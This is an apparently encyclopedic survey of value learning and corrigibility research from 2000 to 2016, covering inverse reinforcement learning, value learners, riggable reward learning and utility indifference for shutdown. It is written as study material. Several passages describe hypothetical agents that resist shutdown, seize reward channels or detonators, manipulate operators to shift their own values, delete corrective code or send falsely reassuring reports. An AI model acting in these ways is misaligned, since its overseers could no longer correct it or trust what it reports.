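# Value learning and corrigibility research from 2000 to 2016

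## Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour

Value learning is the study of machines that learn from evidence which goals to pursue. A corrigible machine tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it, change it or shut it down. Research on both took shape between 2000 and 2016, and both start from the problem that people often cannot write down correctly what they want a machine to do, while a capable machine pursues what they wrote. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with two examples. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his wish was granted literally. A vacuum-cleaning robot rewarded for each bit of dirt it picks up earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and picking it up again.

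Machine learning researchers at Berkeley and Stanford, including Stuart Russell, Andrew Ng and Pieter Abbeel, tried to infer a goal from the behaviour of someone already pursuing it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit called the Singularity Institute until 2013, and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) asked how a very capable agent could learn what to value and still accept correction.

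The Berkeley and Stanford work came first, and its basic model of choice over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions an agent can take, the probabilities that each action will move the world from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. The reward function gives each state or action a number. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away counts γ^t as much as the same reward now. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. The MIRI and FHI researchers mostly used a broader notion, the utility function, which scores whole outcomes or histories, and the agent maximises the expected score.

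Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given and searches for a good policy. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, proposed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means working out the reward function from an observed policy. Rudolf Kalman had raised a version of this problem in control theory in 1964.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) formalised the proposal mathematically and gave two motives for it. The scientific motive is that a biologist modelling bee foraging cannot directly observe how a bee weighs nectar against flight time and the risk of wind and predators, and so has to infer the trade-off from the bee's behaviour. The practical motive is that an engineer who wants a car to drive well has only a rough idea of which reward function would produce good driving, but can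 easily find someone who drives well.

Ng and Russell's reason for inferring the driver's reward function, rather than copying the driver's actions directly, was that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why it is more transferable: a slight change in the environment, such as a different amount of noise in how actions turn out, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function still applies.

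### Which rewards fit a behaviour

Suppose the world has N states. The reward function R is then a list of N numbers. Rename the actions so that a1 is always the one the observed agent takes. P_a1 is an N-by-N table whose row for each state holds the probabilities of landing in every other state after a1, and P_a is the same kind of table for some other action a. I is the identity matrix. Ng and Russell proved that the observed policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

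(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0

holds in every row.

The value of a state, V, is the reward there plus the discounted expected value of the next state: V = R + γP_a1 V. Solving for V gives (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R, the right-hand part of the formula. Multiplying V by P_a1 gives the expected value of the next state if the agent takes its usual action, a1, and multiplying by P_a gives the expected value if it takes a instead. The condition therefore requires that no single departure from the policy lead to a higher expected value in the next state. Oh's derivation in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the reward in the current state drops out because the agent collects it whichever action it takes.

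However, the condition holds for any behaviour if R is zero everywhere, because the left side is then zero. An agent with this reward has no reason to prefer one policy over another. Requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one rules out zero, but still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero.

A world with two states, A and B, shows how different reward functions can fit the same behaviour. The agent has two actions, "go to A" and "go to B", and is observed going from A to B and then staying in B. With discount factor γ, the value of B is R_B/(1 − γ) and the value of A is R_A + γR_B/(1 − γ), so the difference between them is R_B − R_A. The observed behaviour is therefore optimal exactly when R_B ≥ R_A. The reward pairs (R_A, R_B) = (0, 1), (0.9, 1), (−1, −1) and (0, 0) all satisfy this condition.

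Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, so Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose the one that most clearly favours the observed behaviour over the alternatives. They added up, across all states, the margin by which the observed action beats the next best one. They then subtracted a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, because small and mostly zero rewards are simpler. They also capped the rewards, since the margins could otherwise grow without limit. The result is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

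In the two-state world the objective is 2(R_B − R_A) − λ(|R_A| + |R_B|), with each reward limited to between −1 and 1. Raising R_B or lowering R_A by one unit from zero adds 2 to the first term and λ to the penalty. The objective is therefore maximised at (R_A, R_B) = (−1, +1) when λ is below 2, and at (0, 0) when λ is above 2. Ng and Russell pointed out that such a threshold exists in general. Vaidyanath, in a review titled *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommends a λ just below it.

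The inferred rewards of (−1, +1) for A and B are suspect. An agent with rewards (0.9, 1), which finds A nearly as good as B, would behave identically, yet the method assigns A the lowest possible reward. That assignment comes from the heuristic and has no support in the behaviour.

The linear programme for a short list of states is one of three algorithms in the paper. For worlds with too many states to list, Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of known features and checked the condition only at a sample of states. A weighted sum that satisfies every constraint may not exist, so they allowed violations but counted them double. The third algorithm handles the realistic case, where the observer has only some recorded paths instead of the full policy. It starts with a random policy and finds weights under which the recorded behaviour gets more reward than that policy. It then computes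 the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set of policies for comparison, and repeats. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a lecture at Brown University, judged this procedure not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

Ng and Russell ran small tests. In one, an agent starts in the bottom-left square of a 5-by-5 grid, the only reward is in the top-right square, and each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction. Raising λ gave a simpler estimated reward, as shown in plots from the original paper that appear in *Learning from humans* (Alexander, 2018, The Gradient). Ng and Russell also used mountain car, a standard problem about a car in a valley, with position and velocity as the state. They built candidate rewards from 26 bump-shaped functions and tried two true rewards, one that penalised the car for every step until it reached the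 hilltop and one that rewarded it for being at the bottom of the valley.

In an experiment on a continuous grid, the algorithm saw 5,000 paths of 30 steps for each policy. According to class slides on *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the policy that was optimal for the recovered reward differed from the truly optimal policy by 3% to 10%, but earned about as much of the true reward.

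### Performing as well as the expert

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) based a method on the difference between inferring the correct reward and performing well. Apprenticeship learning means learning a task from an expert's demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert tries, not necessarily successfully, to maximise a reward that is a weighted sum of k known features, with unknown weights. For driving, the features might be whether the car has just hit something and which lane it is in.

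A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are the expected discounted totals of each of the k features when the policy is followed from the start. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy's value is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, w·μ(π). The value therefore depends on the policy only through these k numbers. Averaging the discounted feature totals over the demonstrations gives an estimate, μ_E, of the expert's feature expectations.

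One can picture each policy as a point in k-dimensional space, with the expert as a target point. The algorithm closes in on the target:

1. Pick any policy at random and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is no more than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for the reward with weights w, compute its feature expectations, and go back to step 2.

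Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step, which produces a guess at what the expert wants that the earlier policies did not achieve. When the algorithm ends, either a person inspects the resulting policies and picks one, or the computer finds the mixture of them whose feature expectations are closest to the expert's. To follow a mixture, the agent draws one policy at random at the start and uses it throughout.

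If the learned policy's point lies within ε of the expert's, the scores w·μ(π) and w·μ_E are guaranteed to differ by at most ε for any weights w whose absolute values sum to at most 1. This includes the true weights, so the method does not need to find the true reward. In the two-state world, a copy that goes to B and stays there does exactly as well as the original agent, whether the original's reward was (0, 1) or (0.9, 1).

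Abbeel and Ng also proved that the loop stops after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features, and that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough to succeed with probability 1 − δ. This bound is very conservative. With 64 features, γ = 0.99, a 95% chance of success and an allowed shortfall of a tenth of the highest conceivable score, it comes to about 100,000 demonstrations.

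In experiments, the learner needed far fewer demonstrations. The test world was a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 square regions, with rewards in a few of them and a 30% chance that a move would fail and go somewhere random. The learner came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. A method that copied the expert's action in every state it had seen, and acted randomly elsewhere, needed many more. Two other methods learned one fixed rule for each region and never performed as well, because such rules could not express the expert's policy. Specifying in advance which regions carried any reward further reduced the number of demonstrations the learner needed.

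For the driving test, Abbeel and Ng simulated a highway on which the learner's car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars, and can change lanes or leave the road. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" driver avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, while the "nasty" one hit as many cars as possible. Nobody wrote down a reward function. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on 15 features, and in every case the learned policy visibly took on the demonstrated style. The nice demonstration spent 59.8% of the time in the right lane and the learned policy 60.4%, with practically no collisions in either. The nasty policy matched its demonstration less closely, spending 58% of the time in the right lane compared with the human's 47% and colliding somewhat more.

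The fitted weights only partly match the instructions the human driver was following. As expected, collisions got a weight of −0.077 for the nice driver and +0.234 for the nasty one. But the nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left, and the weights for those lanes were nearly equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. Another style called for staying in the middle lane and ignoring all other cars, yet the algorithm gave collisions a small positive weight, treating them as slightly desirable. These mismatches don't contradict Abbeel and Ng's theorem, which guarantees only performance, but they are a reason not to read the weights as a record of what the driver wanted.

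### Experts who make mistakes

Experts make mistakes, so a method that requires a reward function under which every observed action is optimal may find none except zero. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept a probability distribution over reward functions and updated it with each observed action, assuming that an action's probability rises exponentially with its long-run value. A mistake then makes a reward function less probable without ruling it out. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assigned probabilities to whole paths instead. They chose the distribution that matches the expert's feature totals and otherwise assumes as little as possible, which makes a path's probability rise exponentially with its reward. If two of three equally good routes share their first turn, the path model gives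 each route a probability of one third, while the action-by-action model gives the remaining route one half. Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, in a road network of more than 300,000 segments. Its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route.

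Noise of this kind makes the reward easier to infer. The choices of a perfect maximiser in the two-state world show only that B is at least as good as A. If the agent instead chooses with odds that rise exponentially with value, and γ = 0.9, it picks B about 52% of the time with rewards (0.9, 1) and about 86% of the time with (−1, +1). An observer who counts the choices can therefore tell these two reward functions apart, though adding the same constant to both rewards still doesn't change the choice probabilities.

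Whether one needs to tell these reward functions apart depends on what the reward is for. Copying a driver on the same highway doesn't require it. But suppose the only way from A to B now runs through a third state, C, with a reward of −1. For an agent with rewards of 0.9 in A and 1 in B, staying in A forever is worth 9 and crossing is worth 8.1, so it stays. A machine that has inferred rewards of −1 and +1 values staying at −10 and crossing at 6.2, so it crosses. Owain Evans and a co-author recount on the Alignment Forum that some people, most notably Russell, proposed IRL as a way for machines to learn human values. For that purpose, the inferred reward must remain accurate in situations that nobody has demonstrated.

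Recent theory shows exactly how much of the reward function behaviour leaves undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the central theorem for agents with exponential noise. Adding any function Φ of the state to the reward for acting in that state, and subtracting the discounted Φ expected in the next state, leaves behaviour unchanged. Along any path the additions cancel, except for the Φ of the starting state, which no choice can affect. No amount of data can therefore distinguish the new reward from the old. If the reward depends on the state alone, the ambiguity can shrink to an added constant, as it does in the two-state world. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite tables to general spaces of states and actions, where rewards for actions the agent never takes can also have any value that leaves its behaviour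 unchanged.

Researchers have responded either by adding assumptions or by accepting less than exact recovery of the reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) fixes a normalisation that selects one reward from each family of equivalent rewards. This makes the statistics tractable but doesn't identify the true reward within the family. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the family by assuming that the reward is sparse or has a simple matrix structure. More varied data also helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that observing the agent in environments with sufficiently different dynamics is enough for a reward to transfer, even if it remains partly unidentified. For games with several players, *Learning Rewards in Strategic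 Games* (2026) seeks a reward that approximately preserves the players' strategic behaviour rather than exact recovery.

The theorems for noisy agents assume that the watcher knows how the agent turns rewards into actions, which is a large assumption when the agent is a person. The agent that picks B 52% of the time may barely prefer B, or it may badly want B and choose wrongly nearly half the time. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) generalised this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split behaviour into a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions, and showed that any behaviour fits any reward, given a suitable planner. A perfect maximiser of some reward acts exactly like an agent that has the opposite reward and gets every choice wrong, and like an agent that wants nothing and runs on fixed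 habits.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simplicity does not eliminate the absurd explanations, because some of them are about as simple as the simplest explanation available. Separating what people want from what they get wrong requires assumptions about human error that behaviour alone cannot supply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that an expert who just performs the task can be a poor teacher, and MIRI researchers objected that IRL works on observations rather than on the state of the world. In the most widely used form of reward inference today, people choose the better of two outputs from an AI system, and a reward model learns to predict their choices, including the mistaken ones.

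## Agents that are uncertain about what to value

Abbeel and Ng's learner worked from a fixed set of demonstrations that its actions could not change, but a machine that keeps learning what to value while it acts can influence what it learns. In *Learning What to Value*, written at the Singularity Institute, Dewey (2011) proposed a design for such machines, which he called value learners. He started from I. J. Good's theory that ultraintelligent machines would repeatedly improve themselves, after which the fate of human values would depend on the machines' goals.

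### From rewards to a pool of utility functions

An interaction history, h, is the full record of an agent's actions and observations up to some final time. Dewey's agents all evaluate an action a by multiplying the score of each history that could follow by that history's probability, P(h | e, a), where e is the record so far, and adding up the results. They then take the action with the highest total. Dewey compared three ways of scoring a history.

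A reward maximiser adds up the rewards that the history contains:

Σ_h P(h | e, a) × (sum of the rewards in h)

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, receives rewards as signals alongside its other observations, and its designers hope to send them only when it has done something useful. Dewey argued that this stops working as the agent becomes more capable, because the formula favours any history with many rewards in it, however they came about. A weak agent may have no way to get rewards except by doing the work, but a strong one can manipulate the people who send them or take over the reward channel, and it then has a reason to stop anyone from taking the channel back. The argument applies to agents that plan to maximise future reward signals, and training a system with rewards doesn't by itself guarantee that it will plan that way.

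A utility maximiser scores the history with a fixed function U that its designers wrote:

Σ_h P(h | e, a) × U(h)

Seizing a reward channel now gains the agent nothing unless U favours it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that a reward maximiser is a utility maximiser whose U is calculated from the rewards. Dewey's change gives designers more freedom in choosing U. For example, U can take the agent's actions into account and give a low score to histories in which the agent tampered with its sensors.

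Dewey argues that an agent that can't profit from seizing a reward channel also wouldn't rewrite U to something easier to satisfy, because it compares plans using its current U. If it installed an easier function, its future self would work towards something else, and the current U gives that future a low score. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a version of this for agents that modify themselves only when doing so strictly increases expected value.

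Everitt and colleagues worked out when the reasoning holds. In one of their examples, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it make its utility function return the maximum value, whatever happens on the board, by typing a command. The agent will type the command if it scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then. If its predictions ignore how the change would affect its later moves, it is indifferent to the change and may make it by accident. If it foresees the effect and judges it by its present function, it leaves the function alone, because its future self would play worse chess. Dewey's reason therefore holds only for the last kind of agent. Even then, the theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

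Theorists are still developing utility maximisers of this kind. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to utility functions that depend on the whole history. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history and leave some probability unassigned after that. One can interpret this missing probability as the chance that the agent dies or as total ignorance about what comes next. The two interpretations suggest different ways of calculating expected utility.

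The trouble with a fixed U is that the designers have to get it right at the start, since the agent will defend a wrong function as firmly as a right one. Dewey's value learner has a pool of candidate functions instead, and weights each by its probability of being the right one given the history:

Σ_h P(h | e, a) × Σ_U P(U | h) U(h)

The designers supply P(U | h), which determines what counts as evidence about values. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is equally likely to be at home or at work. A correct delivery is worth 1, and looking up the customer's location subtracts 0.1. Guessing is worth 0.5. If the drone looks first, the history will contain the location, P(U | h) will favour the right destination, and the plan is worth 0.9. A drone that judged the same plan by its present, evenly divided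 values would value both destinations equally and rate the plan at only 0.4.

For any given history, the inner sum is a number, so the pool amounts to one complicated utility function of the history, as the post explains. A value learner is thus a special kind of utility maximiser. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning consists of replacing one utility function with another, a foresighted agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. Dewey's rule protects against this by making learning part of the score, so that deleting it would lower the score. The protection is fragile, however, when an agent approximates the rule. An agent that plans only N steps ahead does best by its present standard if its next self plans N − 1 steps ahead, towards the same endpoint, the one after that N − 2, and so on.

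### Whether the agent can steer its own values

If one utility function in the pool is much easier to satisfy than the others, a value learner would seem to gain by making that function more probable. Dewey answered in a footnote that the agent cannot purposefully shift any function's probability. Whether he was right depends on where the probabilities come from.

The expected probability of U after action a is Σ_h P(h | e, a) P(U | h). If both factors come from a single joint distribution over histories and utility functions, this sum equals P(U | e, a). If the agent's choice of action also gives no evidence about which function is right, P(U | e, a) equals P(U | e), the probability before the action. The drone's search will move the probability of "home" from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, with equal chance, so the expected probability stays at 0.5.

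Dewey's formula also allows designers to obtain P(U | h) in other ways. They might stipulate that the right function is whichever one the operator endorsed last. The agent's predictions about the operator are then separate from the rule for updating values, and an agent that can flatter or threaten the operator can raise the expected probability of a convenient function. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests imagining a magic button that rewrites human brains. If pressing it has positive expected utility for the agent, the design has a problem, even if the agent only has to flag pictures of the digit nine using labels that people supply.

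*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) showed how this goes wrong with an example called "Cake or Death", after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to the view that only cakes have value, and 0.5 to the view that only deaths do, with each cake or death worth one unit. Before acting, it can ask its programmers which view is right, and their answer will settle the matter.

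In the naive version, the agent judges everything by its present values. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it has an even chance of baking one cake, which its present values rate at 0.5, or causing three deaths, which they rate at 1.5. The average is 1, so it doesn't ask. The agent errs by using its present values to grade what it will do after it has learned the answer. If it graded each outcome by the values it would hold then, asking would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it would ask.

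Dewey's formula passes this test because the answer is part of the history h, and P(U | h) depends on h. Armstrong objected more narrowly that the formula does not distinguish between worlds that look the same to the agent.

The sophisticated version corrects the naive mistake but still fails. The agent has now worked out that if it asks, the answer will be "cake". Asking therefore leads to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly divided and three deaths are worth 1.5, so it again doesn't ask. It now judges outcomes by the right future values, but its present values are wrong. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" should already value only cake, in which case not asking is also worth 1 and the agent gains nothing by it. The same error can make an agent too eager to ask. If the choice is between three cakes and one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking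 1.5, so the agent would give up as much as 1.5 units of utility to hear an answer it could already predict.

Armstrong's remedy is a condition he called "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever action the agent considers, the probability it expects to assign afterward to each utility function being correct must equal the probability it assigns now. Ordinary Bayesian beliefs about facts already behave this way. The agent can still learn a great deal, as long as it can't predict which way its values will change.

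The condition also has to hold given every possible fact. Suppose the agent can make three units of one thing or one unit of the other, and will learn which is easier to make before it acts. If it thinks cake and death are equally likely to be right, it will make the easy one and expect a value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. But suppose it also knows that, if it asks, it will be told the hard one is right. Asking would leave it with one unit, so it avoids asking. The simple condition still holds, because cake and death are equally likely to be the easy one, and asking therefore leaves the overall probability that each is right at 0.5. But given that cake is easy, asking lowers the probability that cake is right from 0.5 to 0. Under the stronger condition, an agent that knows what the answer would be already gives the easy option no value, so it gains nothing by not asking.

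Armstrong admitted that it "isn't clear how to design such an agent". One could start with rough probabilities and adjust them until all the equations hold, but he didn't know whether that would work in general. He also suspected that a condition covering every fact might be too strong to be useful. He then turned to a cruder design that is indifferent to changes in its values.

### Rigged and unrigged learning

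Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned these puzzles into a general theory. In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. Being a banker yields a reward of 10 and being a doctor yields 1. The child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", so it chooses its career by choosing whom to ask. They call a learning process riggable if, as here, the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects to end up with. The child would ask its mother even if doing so lowered its reward by one point under both reward functions, because it would still get 9 rather than 1. It would then be certain to do worse according to every reward function it might adopt. Armstrong and colleagues proved that unriggable learning never leads to such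 a sacrifice, while any riggable process can be made to lead to one by relabelling its reward functions.

Unriggability is close to what Dewey claimed in his footnote, but it isn't enough to stop an agent from manipulating its rewards. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to swap the rewards without swapping the sides. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent does this, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. The swap changes the probability of each reward function given the result of the toss, which is the gap Armstrong had found in 2015.

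Armstrong and colleagues therefore defined a stricter property, uninfluenceability. In an uninfluenceable learning process, the environment fixes the probability of each reward function, and the agent learns about rewards only by learning which environment it is in. This supplies the joint distribution that Dewey's footnote requires. The child's learning is uninfluenceable if its parents always agree. Given a large enough set of possible environments, any unriggable process is equivalent in expectation to some uninfluenceable one, but the equivalent process may have strange reward functions. For example, if the parents answer independently, it includes a reward function equal to one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's.

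They also trained agents on a grid of twelve squares, with a parent on either side, money above and a stethoscope below. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to go straight to the money without asking either. This scored 4.9 under the agent's own evenly divided values but −0.1 under the doctor's reward function, where it could have scored 0.9. The sophisticated Cake or Death problem thus appears in an ordinary reinforcement learning agent.

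Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to make the agent learn from what would have happened without it. For example, people could tell it to maximise the reward function that someone would have written down and put in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still forge a note, but the forgery would not be evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained. The drawback is that designers must define a great deal in advance. The researchers concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable".

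London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, give a more encouraging result. They require the value an agent places on an option now to equal the value it expects to place on it after further thought, a condition similar to Armstrong's. They prove that if the agent is also uncertain where its thinking will lead, the expected benefit of examining its values is strictly positive. Thinking splits a vague option into more specific ones, and the agent can then pick the best instead of accepting the average. They assume that deciding to think is not itself evidence, much as the argument in Dewey's footnote requires that the agent's action not be evidence about the right utility function.

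All of these results assume there is a right function to learn. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied people whose preferences an AI system can change. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob now rates this at −100, but seeing them would turn him into someone who rates each further exposure at +100. A system that scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Scoring everything by his initial preferences avoids that, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either rewarded influence people may not want or was so restrictive that in many settings the only optimal choice was to do nothing.

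### What the evidence about values has to cover

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom of FHI discussed how to give a machine its values, a task he called value loading. He too used the example of an envelope, in which the agent's final goal is to realise the values described in a sealed letter it hasn't read. The goal stays the same while the agent's beliefs about those values improve.

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, set out MIRI's view of what value learning would require. MIRI published it as a technical report in January 2015, and it appeared at an IJCAI workshop in 2016. Soares stresses that a machine that understands what people intended will not necessarily act on it. Similarly, people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they still use contraceptives.

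Soares argues that simple goals fail because they leave out most of what people care about. In 2001, Hibbard proposed training a recogniser of happy faces, voices and gestures, and then building a machine to bring about as much recognised happiness as possible. The best way to do that is to build enormous numbers of tiny, easily made robots that imitate happy people. The goal counts happy-looking objects but doesn't specify their size or moral worth, so a powerful optimiser pushes both to extremes. Hibbard later accepted the criticism. Patching the goal doesn't help much, because the machine searches for a way around each patch. If the designers require real humans, the machine drugs them, and if they forbid drugs, it stimulates the brain's pleasure centres directly.

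Programmers can train a machine to recognise cats from labelled pictures without writing down a definition of a cat. Soares considers teaching values the same way, with people labelling outcomes as good or bad, and finds obstacles that cat recognition doesn't have. One is what he calls ontology identification. For example, programmers who want a machine to make diamond might label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and write code that finds the atoms in the machine's model of the world. If the machine then discovers nuclear physics, its new model will contain protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms. The code will find no carbon, so the machine will rate every outcome under the new physics as equally worthless. Its behaviour will then depend on the tiny remaining probability that carbon atoms are fundamental after all.

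Soares credits this problem to de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc noted that defining utility over the agent's perceptions, as AIXI does, avoids the problem, because the possible sequences of perceptions stay the same when the agent's theory of physics changes. He found this unsatisfactory, since the builders care about what the agent does to the world. Dewey's utility functions have a similar advantage, because a history of actions and observations keeps its format under any theory of physics. They also have a similar drawback, because somebody still has to work out in which histories diamonds exist.

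Ambiguous examples are another obstacle. Soares retells a well-known parable about a classifier that seemed to detect tanks hidden in woods but had learned to detect brightness, because the photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny one. Labelled examples of happy and suffering people have the same weakness, because few people would think to include a happy-looking robot labelled as worthless. A safe learner would have to notice the ambiguity and ask about it. It would also have to ask important questions, such as whether the people need brains, before asking about details like wind patterns and elevation.

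A machine with a good model of people could answer many such questions itself, and Soares sees inverse reinforcement learning as a step in that direction. He objects that existing versions infer preferences from observations alone. For example, suppose an operator's friend has to go into hiding. The machine can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the savings on the operator and report that all is well. An operator who trusts the report may be happier with what they see in the second case, but would be horrified by the truth. This counts against treating a person's approval of what they see as approval of what happened, though it doesn't rule out methods that also model what the person knows. Later researchers still treat the problem as central. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train a model to report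 that someone has tampered with a camera when the picture looks fine.

Even a perfect model of a person would not show which part of it to count as the person's values. Kaj Sotala argued in 2016 that utility functions handle inner conflict badly, such as when an addict craves a drug but wishes they didn't. He proposed defining human values as mental representations that the brain links to feelings that vary with context.

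Soares also describes a value learner that interferes with its own training. It currently gives its highest ratings to a world full of happy-looking robots, and it predicts that more training data will lower those ratings. It can also delete the code that would lower them. If it takes the action with the highest current rating, it deletes the code. This is the naive mistake from Cake or Death, made by a machine that can modify itself. Soares wanted a system that would give such deletions low ratings, and he wrote that no complete proposal for one existed.

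## Making an agent accept shutdown and changed goals

Soares's value learner protects its current ratings from further training. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) had argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would protect its goals in this way, and would also protect itself. For most goals, an agent is more likely to succeed if it keeps running and keeps the goal, so the argument doesn't need to assume an instinct for survival. In an example of Russell's, a robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so once someone has switched it off. It is also unlikely to fetch the coffee if someone gives it a different goal. Omohundro called self-protection and goal protection drives, and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteract them, though he allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their own utility functions.

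### Indifference to a chance event

Suppose a guard with a detonator is ready to blow up an AI system if it turns against people. A capable system would take control of the detonator before doing anything suspicious. Designers could make the system believe that the guard will never press the detonator, but false beliefs in a very capable system might have unpredictable effects. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) instead proposed changing the system's values so that it doesn't care whether the explosion happens.

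The signal from the detonator passes through a chance event, X, such as a quantum measurement. If X happens, which is almost certain, the signal gets through. Now take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to that moment. E1 is the set of those in which X happens, and E0 is the set of those in which it doesn't. U(E1) and U(E0) are the agent's expected utilities in the two sets. Armstrong left the original utility function u unchanged everywhere except in E1, where he replaced it with

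v = u − U(E1) + U(E0)

If the agent expects a utility of 5 when X happens and 100 when it doesn't, the correction adds 95 to every world with X. The worlds with X and the worlds without it then both have an expected utility of 100, so the agent wouldn't give up even a little utility to disarm the explosives. Its preferences among the worlds with X stay the same, because their utilities all rise by the same amount. The designers don't need to understand u deeply, as long as something can calculate the two expected utilities.

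Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement because the agent can't change the probability of the outcome. The measurement also prevents the agent from ever becoming certain that the signal will get through. If the agent were certain, E0 would have a probability of zero, and calculating U(E0) would mean dividing zero by zero.

The correction covers only X, so the agent still has a reason to stop people from cutting its power in some other way. It also has no reason to protect the detonator, and might dismantle it for parts. Although its beliefs are accurate, it acts as if X were impossible, so it might begin a project that would be disastrous to abandon halfway. Armstrong also warned that an agent that redesigns itself might keep the correction but undermine its purpose, for example by valuing defection more in worlds where the measurement never takes place.

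In the 2015 paper that introduced Cake or Death, Armstrong extended the method to changes of goal. The agent maximises u until a signal tells it to maximise another function, which is now called v. The signal again passes through a chance event that almost always lets it through. When it arrives, the agent's utility function becomes

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u)

Here u→v means that the signal gets through, and u→u means that the chance event blocks it permanently. The two expectations are fixed numbers by the time of the change, so the agent maximises v from then on. If it expected 100 from continuing with u and expects 5 from v, its new function is v + 95. This has an expected value of 100, so the agent neither gains nor loses expected utility from the change.

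Armstrong proved that such an agent acts as a pure u-maximiser before the change and a pure v-maximiser afterwards, with nothing to gain from blocking or hastening the change. It is also indifferent between possible new goals, as long as steering towards one of them doesn't affect u. For example, the child choosing between banking and medicine would have no reason to prefer asking its mother. The proof assumes the agent can produce only a limited amount of utility.

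This indifference makes the agent plan strangely. Suppose it can gain 10 units of u today or 11 next week, and its goal will change tomorrow. It waits for the 11, as if it will still care about u next week, but never collects them because its goal has changed. It will also sacrifice any amount of what it is about to value for a tiny gain in what it values now. Armstrong accepted this as a consequence of indifference but conceded that it might be undesirable. The method also does not specify which goals the designers should install.

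### The 2015 model of a shutdown button

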